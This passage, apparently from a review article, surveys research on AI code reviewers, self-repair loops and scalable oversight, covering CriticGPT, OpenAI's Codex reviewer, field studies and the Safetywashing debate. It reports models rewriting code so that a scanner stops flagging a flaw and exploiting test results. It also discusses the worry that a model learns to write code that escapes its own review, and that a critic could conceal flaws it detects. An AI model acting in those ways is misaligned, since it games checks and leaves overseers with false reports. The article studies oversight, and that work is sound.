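External feedback can supply an attack that the reviewing model missed. For `find_user`, this would be a test that passes in the malicious name and checks that no rows come back. Liang and colleagues studied such tests on 31 Python tasks with four Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each task had visible tests for use in the loop and hidden tests for the final score. The hidden security tests used different forms of attack from the visible ones.

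Every loop started from the same 465 programs as the condition without feedback, so the experiment separates the effect of repair from luck in the first draft. If a program failed a visible test, the model could revise it up to twice. One version of the feedback contained all the failure logs, and the other contained at most two failures, with security failures first.

| Feedback | Programs revised | Became secure and working | Stopped being secure and working | Lost working functions |
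|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failure logs | 252 | 83 | 3 | 15 |
| Selected failures, security first | 252 | 80 | 0 | 8 |

The last column counts programs that passed the hidden functional tests before the revision and failed them afterwards. Most of these were already insecure, so a score for overall success does not show this damage. The two kinds of feedback had the same outcome for 453 of the 465 programs, and each did better on six of the others. Getting a real failure back therefore mattered more than how the message presented it. The study did not include resampling, so a fresh attempt might also have produced some of the roughly 80 successes.

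Among programs that passed the visible tests, repaired ones failed hidden tests more often than those that had passed from the start. Before any feedback, 213 programs passed all the visible tests, and 12 of them (5.6 per cent) failed hidden ones. After the selected feedback, 360 passed the visible tests and 50 of those failed hidden ones. The loop did not change the first 213, so 38 of the 147 newly passing programs, about a quarter, were still insecure or broken. This is probably partly because the programs that needed repair came from harder tasks.

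In one case, a program that checked web addresses passed every visible test but accepted several disguised addresses in the hidden tests. One disguise puts a trusted name before an @ sign, as in `https://bank.example@attacker.example`, which leads to the attacker's site. Once the visible tests pass, the loop receives no more error feedback, so more rounds would make no difference.

Showing the models all the visible tests before they wrote any code also raised joint success in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, but lowered it in the other two. The average increase across all nine was 19.3 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one benchmark, all 55 programs written this way passed the visible tests, so the loop never started, although 18.2 per cent failed hidden tests.

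The choice of tasks also affects how useful feedback appears. A pilot study showed large gains on three tasks, but Liang and colleagues had selected those tasks because the first programs failed or gave the loop something to work on. On 11 tasks chosen without regard to how the first programs performed, feedback led to revisions of only 21 of 110 programs and repaired four. No comparison in the study was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so its counts are better evidence that such repairs happen than of how often they would happen elsewhere.

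### Repairing whole applications

*Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) applied a similar loop to larger programs. ChatGPT had written a course-management web application in PHP, JavaScript and Python. Functional tests checked its normal features, and exploits (working attacks on particular flaws) checked its security. In each of up to four rounds, the repairing model wrote a report on each flaw and patched the code, then both kinds of test ran again.

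For whole applications and for single requirements, such as managing assignments, the model had to find the flaws itself. For single files, the prompt described the flaw and included the exploit.

| Scope and repairing model | Cases | Secure and working after one round | After up to four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole application, ChatGPT-5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| One requirement, ChatGPT-5 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
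| One file, ChatGPT-5 | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| One file, GLM-5 | 20 | 18 | 20 |

Cheng concludes that repair becomes more reliable as its scope narrows. The comparison between requirements and files can't establish this, because the prompts for single files also revealed the flaw. The comparison between applications and requirements is fairer, but it included only three applications.

A security score alone can mislead, since an exploit can fail because the page it attacks no longer works. In the PHP results, every exploit against the whole application failed from the second round on, but so did every functional test. For three of the five PHP requirements, the first repair blocked all the exploits but broke normal features, and only one of the three recovered within four rounds. The record for the Python application lists errors in the exploit tests even in the round that Cheng counts as a success,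 so that result may partly reflect attacks that crashed.

The perfect final scores for single files should also be read narrowly, because the model saw the exploit while repairing the code, and the same exploit was then used to test the repair. A patch that blocked only that form of the attack would have passed.

### When one scanner gives the feedback and the score

Writing a security test for every request takes effort, so many loops use a static analyser instead. Gong and colleagues built such a loop with two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Bandit. When either reported a flaw, the model received the type of weakness and tried again, for up to five rounds. The table gives the average percentage of initially flagged programs that the loop repaired.

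| Repairing model | GPT-3.5's programs | GPT-4's programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4 | 77.4 | 85.5 |

Most of the progress came in the first two rounds. With the scanners, GPT-4 did better on its own programs than on GPT-3.5's, the reverse of the earlier "blind spot". This is another reason to doubt that the bias was large, but the two experiments used different tasks, so the change does not show that the scanners removed a bias.

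The loop's success rates depend on what the scanners can detect. CodeQL could check for the relevant weakness in only 67 of the 121 tasks, so Gong and colleagues restricted the experiment to those. The loop also used the scanners' results to determine which repairs to accept, and people reviewed code only at the end.

Even for weaknesses that a scanner covers, a lack of warnings is weak evidence that code is secure. Mou and colleagues compared CodeQL's results with the judgments of human experts on three sets of programs written by language models. The two agreed on 63, 71 and 56 per cent of programs, with the lowest agreement on repaired code. CodeQL rated the share of secure programs 34 to 37 percentage points higher than the experts did, so most of its errors were missed flaws. Among 484 programs in Gong and colleagues' data, CodeQL raised no false alarms and Bandit raised four.

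Missed flaws distort a study most when the same scanner supplies the feedback and the score. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are vulnerable and the scanner detects flaws in 30 of them. The model fixes 20 of those 30 and rewrites the other ten so that the scanner no longer detects the flaw, as with the partial fixes in Rashidi's study. The scanner now reports no flaws, but 40 programs are still vulnerable. A second scanner would help only as far as it detects flaws that the first one misses. This distortion may partly explain why the analyser loop in Kadam's comparison beat best-of-n only on the number of warnings.

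VC-Judge, which uses a language model as the judge, estimated the share of secure programs to within about 6 percentage points of the experts' figures on all three sets, much closer than CodeQL did. Its training data included programs from the same benchmark, which may have helped. It disagreed with the experts on about a quarter of individual programs, but its overall estimates stayed close because its missed flaws and false alarms largely cancelled out. Such a judge may be good enough to compare two models' average security, but developers can't rely on it to determine whether a particular program is safe to use.

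## AI code reviewers working with people: trials and deployment

Many companies now have a model comment on proposed code changes and let a person decide how to respond. The model does not have to be reliable on its own, because a developer can dismiss false alarms. But this works as a check only if the comments reveal bugs that people would have missed and people still look for bugs that the model misses.

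### CriticGPT and its planted bugs

OpenAI ran an early trial of this kind. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and the code written in answer, then attaches comments to quoted passages. They wanted to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers, because those ratings become its training signal. The training had four steps:

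1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries.
2. The same contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code, including one made from their own description.
3. A reward model learned to predict the rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

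At inference time, a search procedure compared 28 critiques and kept the one with the highest total of reward score and a bonus for each passage it commented on. Raising the bonus produced longer critiques, which reported more real bugs but also more invented ones. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors often disagreed about critiques of unaltered code.

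In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`. It checked that the path began with those characters, so a file in `/safedir2` would also pass. CriticGPT identified this bug but exaggerated a minor issue, that the program opened files only for reading.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python wrote their own critiques. They spent about 50 minutes on each and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63 per cent of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The table compares people, the model and teams on these natural bugs.

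| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor starting from CriticGPT's critique | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Contractors who worked in teams with CriticGPT often deleted its comments and less often added their own. They mainly filtered out false alarms and found little that the model had missed.

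People had already caught all the natural bugs, so these bugs can't show whether the critic finds what people overlook. Another test came closer to measuring this by using ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who saw its critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of the "flawless" answers. The two rates are not fully comparable, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Most of the answers in this test also did not contain code.

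CriticGPT's critiques made no significant difference when contractors judged solutions to hard competition problems. The contractors saw one passing and one failing solution and had 20 minutes to tell which was which, without running them. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt to find the fault.

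### What OpenAI changed for the Codex reviewer

CriticGPT read short pieces of code in isolation. Its successor reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers can discuss before merging them into a project. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this reviewer, which OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. All the paper's figures are self-reported.

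The Codex reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. In OpenAI's evaluation, experienced engineers judged review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with the same access than when it saw only the changed lines. Dedicated training improved the results further.

A reviewer has to trade recall, the share of real bugs it reports, against precision, the share of its reports that are right. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a comment should maximise

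P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where the *C* terms are the cost that a correct warning saves, the cost of checking the comment, and the damage from a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. A warning that would save an hour is then worth making if it has more than a one in three chance of being right. A comment about a typo that would save five minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. But a warning about a flaw that would cost 100 hours is worth making at a probability of 1 per cent. The formula therefore does not justify silence about unlikely but very serious flaws, which a reviewer tuned only for precision would leave out.

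OpenAI uses separate designs for checking code during training and reviewing it in deployment. A training check can be oversensitive, since no developer has to read its false alarms, and it can use extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn that training a model too heavily to satisfy a checker may produce behaviors, such as excessive caution, that make its code harder to review well.

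### One model as author and reviewer

The Codex reviewer commented on 36 per cent of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Of those comments, 46 per cent led to a code change, compared with 53 per cent of comments on human-written pull requests. The gap could mean that the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code, or that people take less trouble over code they did not write. A change also doesn't prove that the comment was right. Authors often made the changes with help from Codex, so in some cases the same model may have written, criticised and repaired the code.

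Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the same underlying model both writes the code and reviews it. They have no direct way to measure whether the model is learning to write code that escapes its own review, so they monitor this by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems worth acting on in Codex's code and in people's code. They report that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, "suggesting that oversight is not being meaningfully weakened".

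Acceptance rates cannot support that conclusion, because they don't reflect bugs that the model misses both when writing code and when reviewing it. Suppose Codex writes 100 changes, and 30 contain a bug that the reviewer could recognise. The reviewer reports 20 of these bugs and raises 20 false alarms. If only the correct reports are acted on, the acceptance rate is 50 per cent. Suppose a later version of the model also adds a bug to each of 30 other changes because of a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares. The reviewer makes the same 40 comments and the acceptance rate is still 50 per cent, but the number of missed bugs has risen from 10 to 40.

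OpenAI's experiment on computing budgets gives more reason for concern. It measured how many known problems GPT-5.1-Codex found with different amounts of computation. An earlier reviewing model had reported these problems, and people had confirmed them. Even with a small budget, GPT-5.1-Codex found a large share of the severe ones. But its recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on Codex's code, and fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the bugs in Codex's code may have been harder to find. The test also leaves out shared blind spots, since it includes only bugs that an earlier model had found.

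Laboratory experiments have found that models can judge code more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own, though less so in a fresh conversation. Having a different model review the code avoids that bias but does not always improve the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 LiveCodeBench problems. Reviewers worked only from the task description and the draft, without running code or seeing test results. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

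| Author | No review | Review by the same model | Review by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |

GPT-5.5 solved 15 more problems, a gain of 12.9 points, when it reviewed its own drafts without any outside signal. Most older experiments on code found much worse results for intrinsic self-correction. Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own work, and its solutions got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed them. Claude working alone also solved more problems than any combination that started with GPT-5.5's drafts. The results seem to depend more on which model is the better programmer than on whether the reviewer is independent.

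AI products that review coding agents' pull requests mostly review their own. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents and found that 8.8 per cent had an AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed 45,269, with some receiving both kinds of review. Three of the four products compared left 58 to 65 per cent more comments, on average, on their own pull requests than on those of other products. This does not suggest leniency, but a small number of heavily reviewed pull requests accounted for most of the difference. They counted comments, not bugs found, and one product can use different models for writing and reviewing.

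### How many real bugs a reviewer finds

To measure missed bugs, researchers need a record of bugs that does not come from the reviewer. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built one with 1,000 tasks from the history of 98 open-source projects. Half of the tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer caught before the change was merged, and half contain a bug that got past review and was later reported and fixed. Most of the team works at Microsoft, which sells a code review product.

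The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2 per cent of those they had missed, counting only its five most serious comments on each change. Its overall rate was 71.9 per cent, compared with 47.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Current models can therefore find many bugs that human reviewers miss. However, the test cannot include bugs that nobody has found, does not count false alarms, and does not separate code that the reviewing model wrote from other code.

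The reviewers' performance was up to 25.5 per cent lower on 800 tasks from private repositories at one large company. More of the bugs there were impossible to infer from the changed lines alone. The reviewers also rarely ran code, although they could, and Opus 5 did so in fewer than one turn in ten. In some failures, they relied on a misleading code comment or description of the change. Prompting them to explore the repository improved performance by up to 5.8 per cent and cost about 10 per cent more, while using several agents improved it by 4.7 per cent and cost more than five times as much.

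### What developers do with the comments

Working outside the companies that make these tools, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 AI review comments in 341 open-source Python projects for *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*. Developers marked 72.9 per cent of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2 per cent of Cursor's and 54.8 per cent of Codex's.

These rates do not rank the tools by accuracy, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, or follow a comment without marking it. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments developers had left unresolved. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment or already acted on it. In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, often for reasons the reviewer could not have seen, and in 67 the comment was wrong. The best predictor of resolution was whether the comment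 included a ready-made code change, so the rate partly measures how easy it is to accept a suggestion.

Company figures vary just as widely. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a Google report in which developers resolved 40 per cent of the comments from its AutoCommenter tool. It also cites an industrial study in which developers resolved 73.8 per cent of comments but took longer to close pull requests.

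### Review load and escaped defects

The most detailed field study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company. The company provided the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, its technology chief set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by moving reviews to AI.

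| Share of pull requests (%) | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| Any AI review | about 19 | about 84 |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39 | about 21 |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50 | about 50 |

A typical reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

There was no sudden rise in escaped defects. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He et al. caution that these measures miss many defects, as well as incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study also can't show that AI review prevented defects, because AI writing and AI review spread through the company together and no comparable group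 had only one of them.

Companies' own claims about defects have similar gaps. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged pull requests now need later bug fixes, but give no figures or comparison group. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that people revert changes handled by Meta's automated review system a third as often as other changes. The system handles up to 25,000 changes a day, but it accepts only those it classes as low-risk, so one would expect a lower rate even if the review added nothing.

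Developers who have used AI for code review tend to think it helps. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft. Of those who had used AI for review, 78 per cent said it improved the quality of their reviews and 4 per cent said it made them worse. Sixty-eight per cent said it made their reviews faster, and 11 per cent said it made them slower.

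Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. About 9 per cent of the people invited responded, and their answers measure opinions, not bugs. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

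### When people stop checking

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54 per cent of respondents said that AI comments missed important problems at least half the time, and 46 per cent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Developers suggested useful remedies for most of the difficulties with AI review, such as giving the AI reviewer project-specific instructions, but none for over-reliance.

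False alarms can also do harm if people trust them. One developer described colleagues changing code in response to AI comments that looked plausible but made no sense, which introduced new problems. Accepting such a comment without checking it does the same damage as a self-repair loop that rewrites a correct program.

Trębacz (2025) said in a talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (also the title of the written account), that people were starting to treat approval from OpenAI's reviewer as verification too, although OpenAI's measure of missed problems did not yet show much harm. She had several times thought that a comment on her own old code was wrong, and found only after an hour's work that it was right. A developer with dozens of comments to read can't spend an hour on each, so even a conscientious one may have to accept or dismiss many of them without checking carefully.

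Some changes receive no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests. Of the agent-written pull requests that received any review, 57.6 per cent were reviewed only by AI agents and 8.1 per cent only by people. For human-written pull requests, the figures were 52.9 and 25.2 per cent.

Frontier AI companies also use AI to decide which of their agents' actions people should look at. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's own disclosures, that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week and that staff read about 50 of them. These monitors look for misconduct rather than review code, but they share a weakness with AI code reviewers, because staff who read only flagged transcripts will not see what the monitors missed.

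## Whether this research advances safety or mainly capabilities

Better critics make coding products more valuable, so companies have a reason to build them even if they don't care about safety. Researchers therefore disagree about whether work on critics and self-repair loops is safety research. The dispute is about whether this work makes differential progress, which means improving the safety of AI systems more than their general abilities.

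### The case that checking must keep pace

Trębacz and colleagues argue that as models get better at writing code, they must also get better at checking it. Coding agents produce more code than people can review thoroughly, and that code may contain severe flaws, whether accidental or intentional. On this view, making the reviewer a good product also serves safety, because it helps only if developers use it. Wide use also exposes it to kinds of code that laboratory tests leave out. OpenAI treats code review as one of several layers of defence, alongside monitoring of models' reasoning, actions and internal activations.

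*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) makes an older version of the argument, about training models on human ratings. If raters miss a type of flaw, the model may learn to produce answers that look good but contain it. A critic as capable as the model that wrote the answer could point out such flaws, and raters could check them for themselves, because confirming a reported bug is easier than finding one.

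Saunders and colleagues tested this on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People who saw model-written critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. For some summaries, the human writers had deliberately hidden a flaw, which readers found 45 per cent of the time with critiques and 27 per cent without. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. The argument depends on this trend, though Saunders and colleagues say they have no strong reason to think it is fundamental.

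### The case that companies would build critics anyway

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, describe the opposing view, that scalable oversight is capabilities work for a later stage of AI. On this view, once models surpass the people who rate them, developers will need better feedback than people can give just to keep improving their products. Calling this work "safety" then hides an ordinary gain in ability, hence the paper's title. They also list arguments on the other side, including that nobody could supervise superhuman AI without scalable oversight. They call all of these arguments dubious and prefer to rely on measurement.

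Researchers often motivate scalable oversight with the example of an AI that runs a company. Krueger, in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, thinks nobody should be aiming for that. Krueger wants developers to make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people can judge unaided, and to agree not to go further. To someone who holds this view, scalable oversight looks mostly like capabilities research.

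Researchers can still defend the work by saying that someone else will do it if they don't. Krueger accepts that this can justify the work but urges extreme caution with the argument. At certain tipping points the claim stops being true, because one researcher's refusal can shift what a whole field considers acceptable. Those points differ between kinds of research.

One commenter on the post expects capabilities researchers to make superhuman training methods their top priority as soon as the problem becomes tractable. The commenter therefore thinks safety researchers should leave the general problem to them and work on narrower ones, such as supervising judgements about human wellbeing. Another commenter, replying to Krueger, argues that a system clever enough to run a company is dangerous whether or not anybody gives it the job. In this commenter's view, if developers keep training more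 capable models but can supervise them only through feedback from the world, the models will get better at predicting and manipulating that feedback. For code, that feedback is largely test results, which models already exploit. This commenter would rather stop developers from building such capable systems than discourage work on supervising them.

A separate objection is that capability gains shorten the time left for safety research. Suppose that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four problems that each need 25 consecutive years of thought. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years leaves 24, which is too few for those four problems even if the project completes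 the other 900 person-years of work. People who reason this way reject the defence that a project yields two units of safety for each unit of capability.

The numbers are invented, and the conclusion assumes that extra researchers or AI assistants can't speed up some problems. Studies of how current models behave, including most work on critics, are mostly research that many people can do in parallel. So if the argument is right, it counts against critics that noticeably speed up AI development.

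But this objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies would build the same critics anyway. If companies would build them just as soon, the world loses almost no time when a safety researcher builds one, but the researcher also contributes almost nothing. If companies would build them later or not at all, the researcher does contribute something, and the world does lose time. A critic for ordinary product bugs is probably closer to the first case, since customers notice those bugs and complain. Companies have less commercial reason to build a critic for flaws that customers rarely notice.

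In 2026 some safety researchers complained that their field put too much effort into scheming, where an AI covertly pursues its own goals, and too little into scalable oversight. Others agreed that the field neglected AI's performance on work that is extremely hard to check, but wanted more effort on scheming for now because progress there seemed easier. A supporter of more oversight work conceded that it overlaps with general capabilities work, which makes it awkward for a safety researcher to do.

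### What "Safetywashing" measured

Ren and colleagues tried to settle such disputes by testing whether safety benchmarks rank models differently from capability benchmarks. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Put the scores of *m* models on *b* capability benchmarks in a table *B*, and rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ.
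3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and the score on a safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer. Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 100 per cent if the two orders are identical and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other.

The capabilities score came from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and it accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in benchmark results across 26 chat models. Ren and colleagues also correlated safety scores with training computation for the models where they could estimate it.

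| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities (%) | Correlation with training compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8 | 91.6 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 | −66.8 |

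Researchers use the GPQA and QuALITY benchmarks in experiments on scalable oversight. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so these two tracked general capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests do. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40 per cent low.

If the correlation is high, a developer can probably raise the score just by training a larger model, so a higher score is poor evidence of work specific to safety. Ren and colleagues add that if a benchmark measures a real safety property and still tracks capability, the property will probably improve by itself, and researchers should work instead on problems that persist. A low correlation does not by itself make a benchmark good, and they do not claim that it does.

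The result is much weaker evidence about whether critics help people supervise AI. In oversight experiments using the GPQA and QuALITY question sets, a person who could not answer the questions alone gets help from a model. Researchers measure how much the person's accuracy improves, which is different from the model's own score. Ren and colleagues reply that methods developed on such questions tend to be ways of getting more correct answers, and that conventions for using the questions properly, such as comparing methods on a fixed model, have historically been weak.

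A correlation between models' rankings at writing and reviewing code also cannot show whether review keeps up with the amount of code being written. Suppose a weak model writes 100 programs, 40 of them faulty, and its review catches half of the faulty ones, missing 20. A stronger model writes 1,000 programs, 200 of them faulty, and catches 80 per cent of the faulty ones, missing 40. The stronger model is better at both writing and reviewing, so the rankings agree perfectly, but twice as many faulty programs get through.

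The choice of metric can also decide the answer. In the same paper, two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, gave opposite results on one set of questions. The Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, and root-mean-square calibration error had 20.1 per cent. The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together. If *c* is the model's confidence and *P* is how often it is right at that confidence, then

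Brier score = E[(*P* − *c*)²] + E[*P*(1 − *P*)].

The first term of the Brier score is calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose one code reviewer is always 90 per cent confident and is right 90 per cent of the time, while another is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. Both have zero calibration error, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. Training a critic on calibration error alone could therefore reward it for being candid about its uncertainty without rewarding it for being a better programmer.

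### Newer measurements

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks from the main analysis, partly because some had scores too close together to separate the models. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others of their own kind. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models scored worse. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones, were exceptions. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024, so it is not limited to the older models that Ren and colleagues used.

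The study has no category for scalable oversight, so it doesn't update the figures for GPQA and QuALITY as oversight benchmarks. It did find that benchmarks scored by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing did. If an AI judge grades both a critic model's safety and its usefulness, some of the agreement between the two scores may therefore come from the judge.

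R-Judge is a closer match to code review. In this test, a model reads 571 records of agents' actions and labels each as safe or unsafe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared R-Judge scores with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for 20 models from 2024 and 2025.

| R-Judge measure | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Catching unsafe records without too many false alarms | 0.76 |
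| Balanced accuracy | Being right about both safe and unsafe records | 0.71 |
| Specificity | Not raising false alarms about safe records | 0.16 |

The same judgements can therefore look like a capability test or not, depending on how they are scored. Specificity is no better as a measure of safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would get a perfect score. F1 has the opposite weakness. On CoV-Eval, a reviewer that called every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. Small samples add to the uncertainty, as the correlation between specificity and MMLU had been 0.85 when only the first nine models were included.

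Correlations also don't establish what a safety benchmark should measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that such benchmarks should assess a system's potential to cause harm rather than its proficiency. By that standard, GPT-5 may count as worse than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not. Ren and colleagues agree that more capable models aren't safer overall, and found strong negative correlations between capability and safety scores on tests of knowledge useful for weapons. Likewise, a critic that gets better at finding vulnerabilities could become more useful to attackers as well as defenders.

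### Using a model to check a model

Krueger later added that his main worry was circular reasoning, rather than the boost to capabilities. If developers conclude that a system is safe because an AI assistant helped them check it, they are assuming that the assistant was safe. They could have checked that assistant with an earlier one, but they would still have to establish the safety of the first assistant in the chain some other way. Krueger doesn't think anyone has built that first trustworthy assistant.

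In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, written at the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) show how the chain could fail even if it starts well. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish that the next one is safe. Even if the agents are not scheming, they might produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment, because people judge such research unreliably and training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

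The argument about shared errors applies directly to code review. Copies of a model have the same weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose three copies review a program and each misses 10 per cent of bugs. If their misses were independent, only one bug in 1,000 would get past all three. But if half of each copy's misses come from a misunderstanding that all three share, about one bug in 20 gets through. Treating the three approvals as independent evidence would then underestimate the rate of missed bugs by a factor of about 50.

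People share biases too, and Bowkis and colleagues don't claim to have measured how much more often AI errors coincide than human ones. They argue that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine judgements whose errors are linked. In debate, for instance, two models argue so that a person can settle a large question by judging one small step. That works if the steps fit together by deduction, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings that may all rest on the same assumption.

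As a partial remedy, Krueger proposes deploying a system only if unaided people and AI-assisted people both judge it safe. A bad assistant then can't win approval for a system that people would have rejected on their own. The rule helps less with flaws that only a good assistant could find, since the unaided reviewers would miss those too.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that scalable oversight needs more research. They suggest experiments on problems that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, so that researchers could use the experts' answers to check whether a method helped the non-experts. This would weaken the circularity, because the evidence that the assistant can be trusted would come from people who did not rely on it. The circularity would remain for problems that no expert can judge.

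### Whether a model reports the flaws it can detect

Saunders and colleagues offer a measurement that separates a critic's skill from its candour, at least in part. It compares three abilities of one model:

- Generating (G): how good are the model's answers on average?
- Discriminating (D): how good are they if the model writes two answers and keeps the one that it scores as less likely to contain a flaw?
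- Critiquing (C): how good are they if the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critiques are valid and how serious the faults are, and the answer with the less serious fault wins?

All three are on the same scale, so one can subtract them. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's programs are correct. Picking perfectly between two independent programs would raise this to 1 − 0.4² = 84 per cent. If using the model's own scores gives 76 per cent and using its critiques gives 70, then D − G is 16 points, C − G is 10 and D − C is 6. D − G is a form of the generation-verification gap. The D − C gap suggests that the model can identify some programs as worse without explaining to a person what is wrong with them.

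D − C was positive for summaries and for logic puzzles that required satisfying a set of conditions. It was negative for addition and for multiple-choice reading questions. For summaries, it stayed roughly constant as models got larger. Larger models found more flaws, but Saunders and colleagues saw no sign that the models' critiques were catching up with what the models could detect.

A positive gap does not prove that a model is hiding anything. If the model has learned that some writers make more mistakes, its score for a summary might reflect the writing style, with no particular flaw to report. A negative gap is possible because a person filters the critiques, so the model can offer a low-confidence guess without lowering its result if the person rejects it.

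The method also can't detect consistent deception, which matters for safety. A model concealing a flaw could give the program a good score and write a critique that omits the flaw, and the gap between the two would be close to zero. The method can only reveal when a model fails to put its knowledge into words. Saunders and colleagues did not test code, and their models learned to criticise by imitating people. It is unclear whether a 2026 model trained by reinforcement learning has a similar gap.

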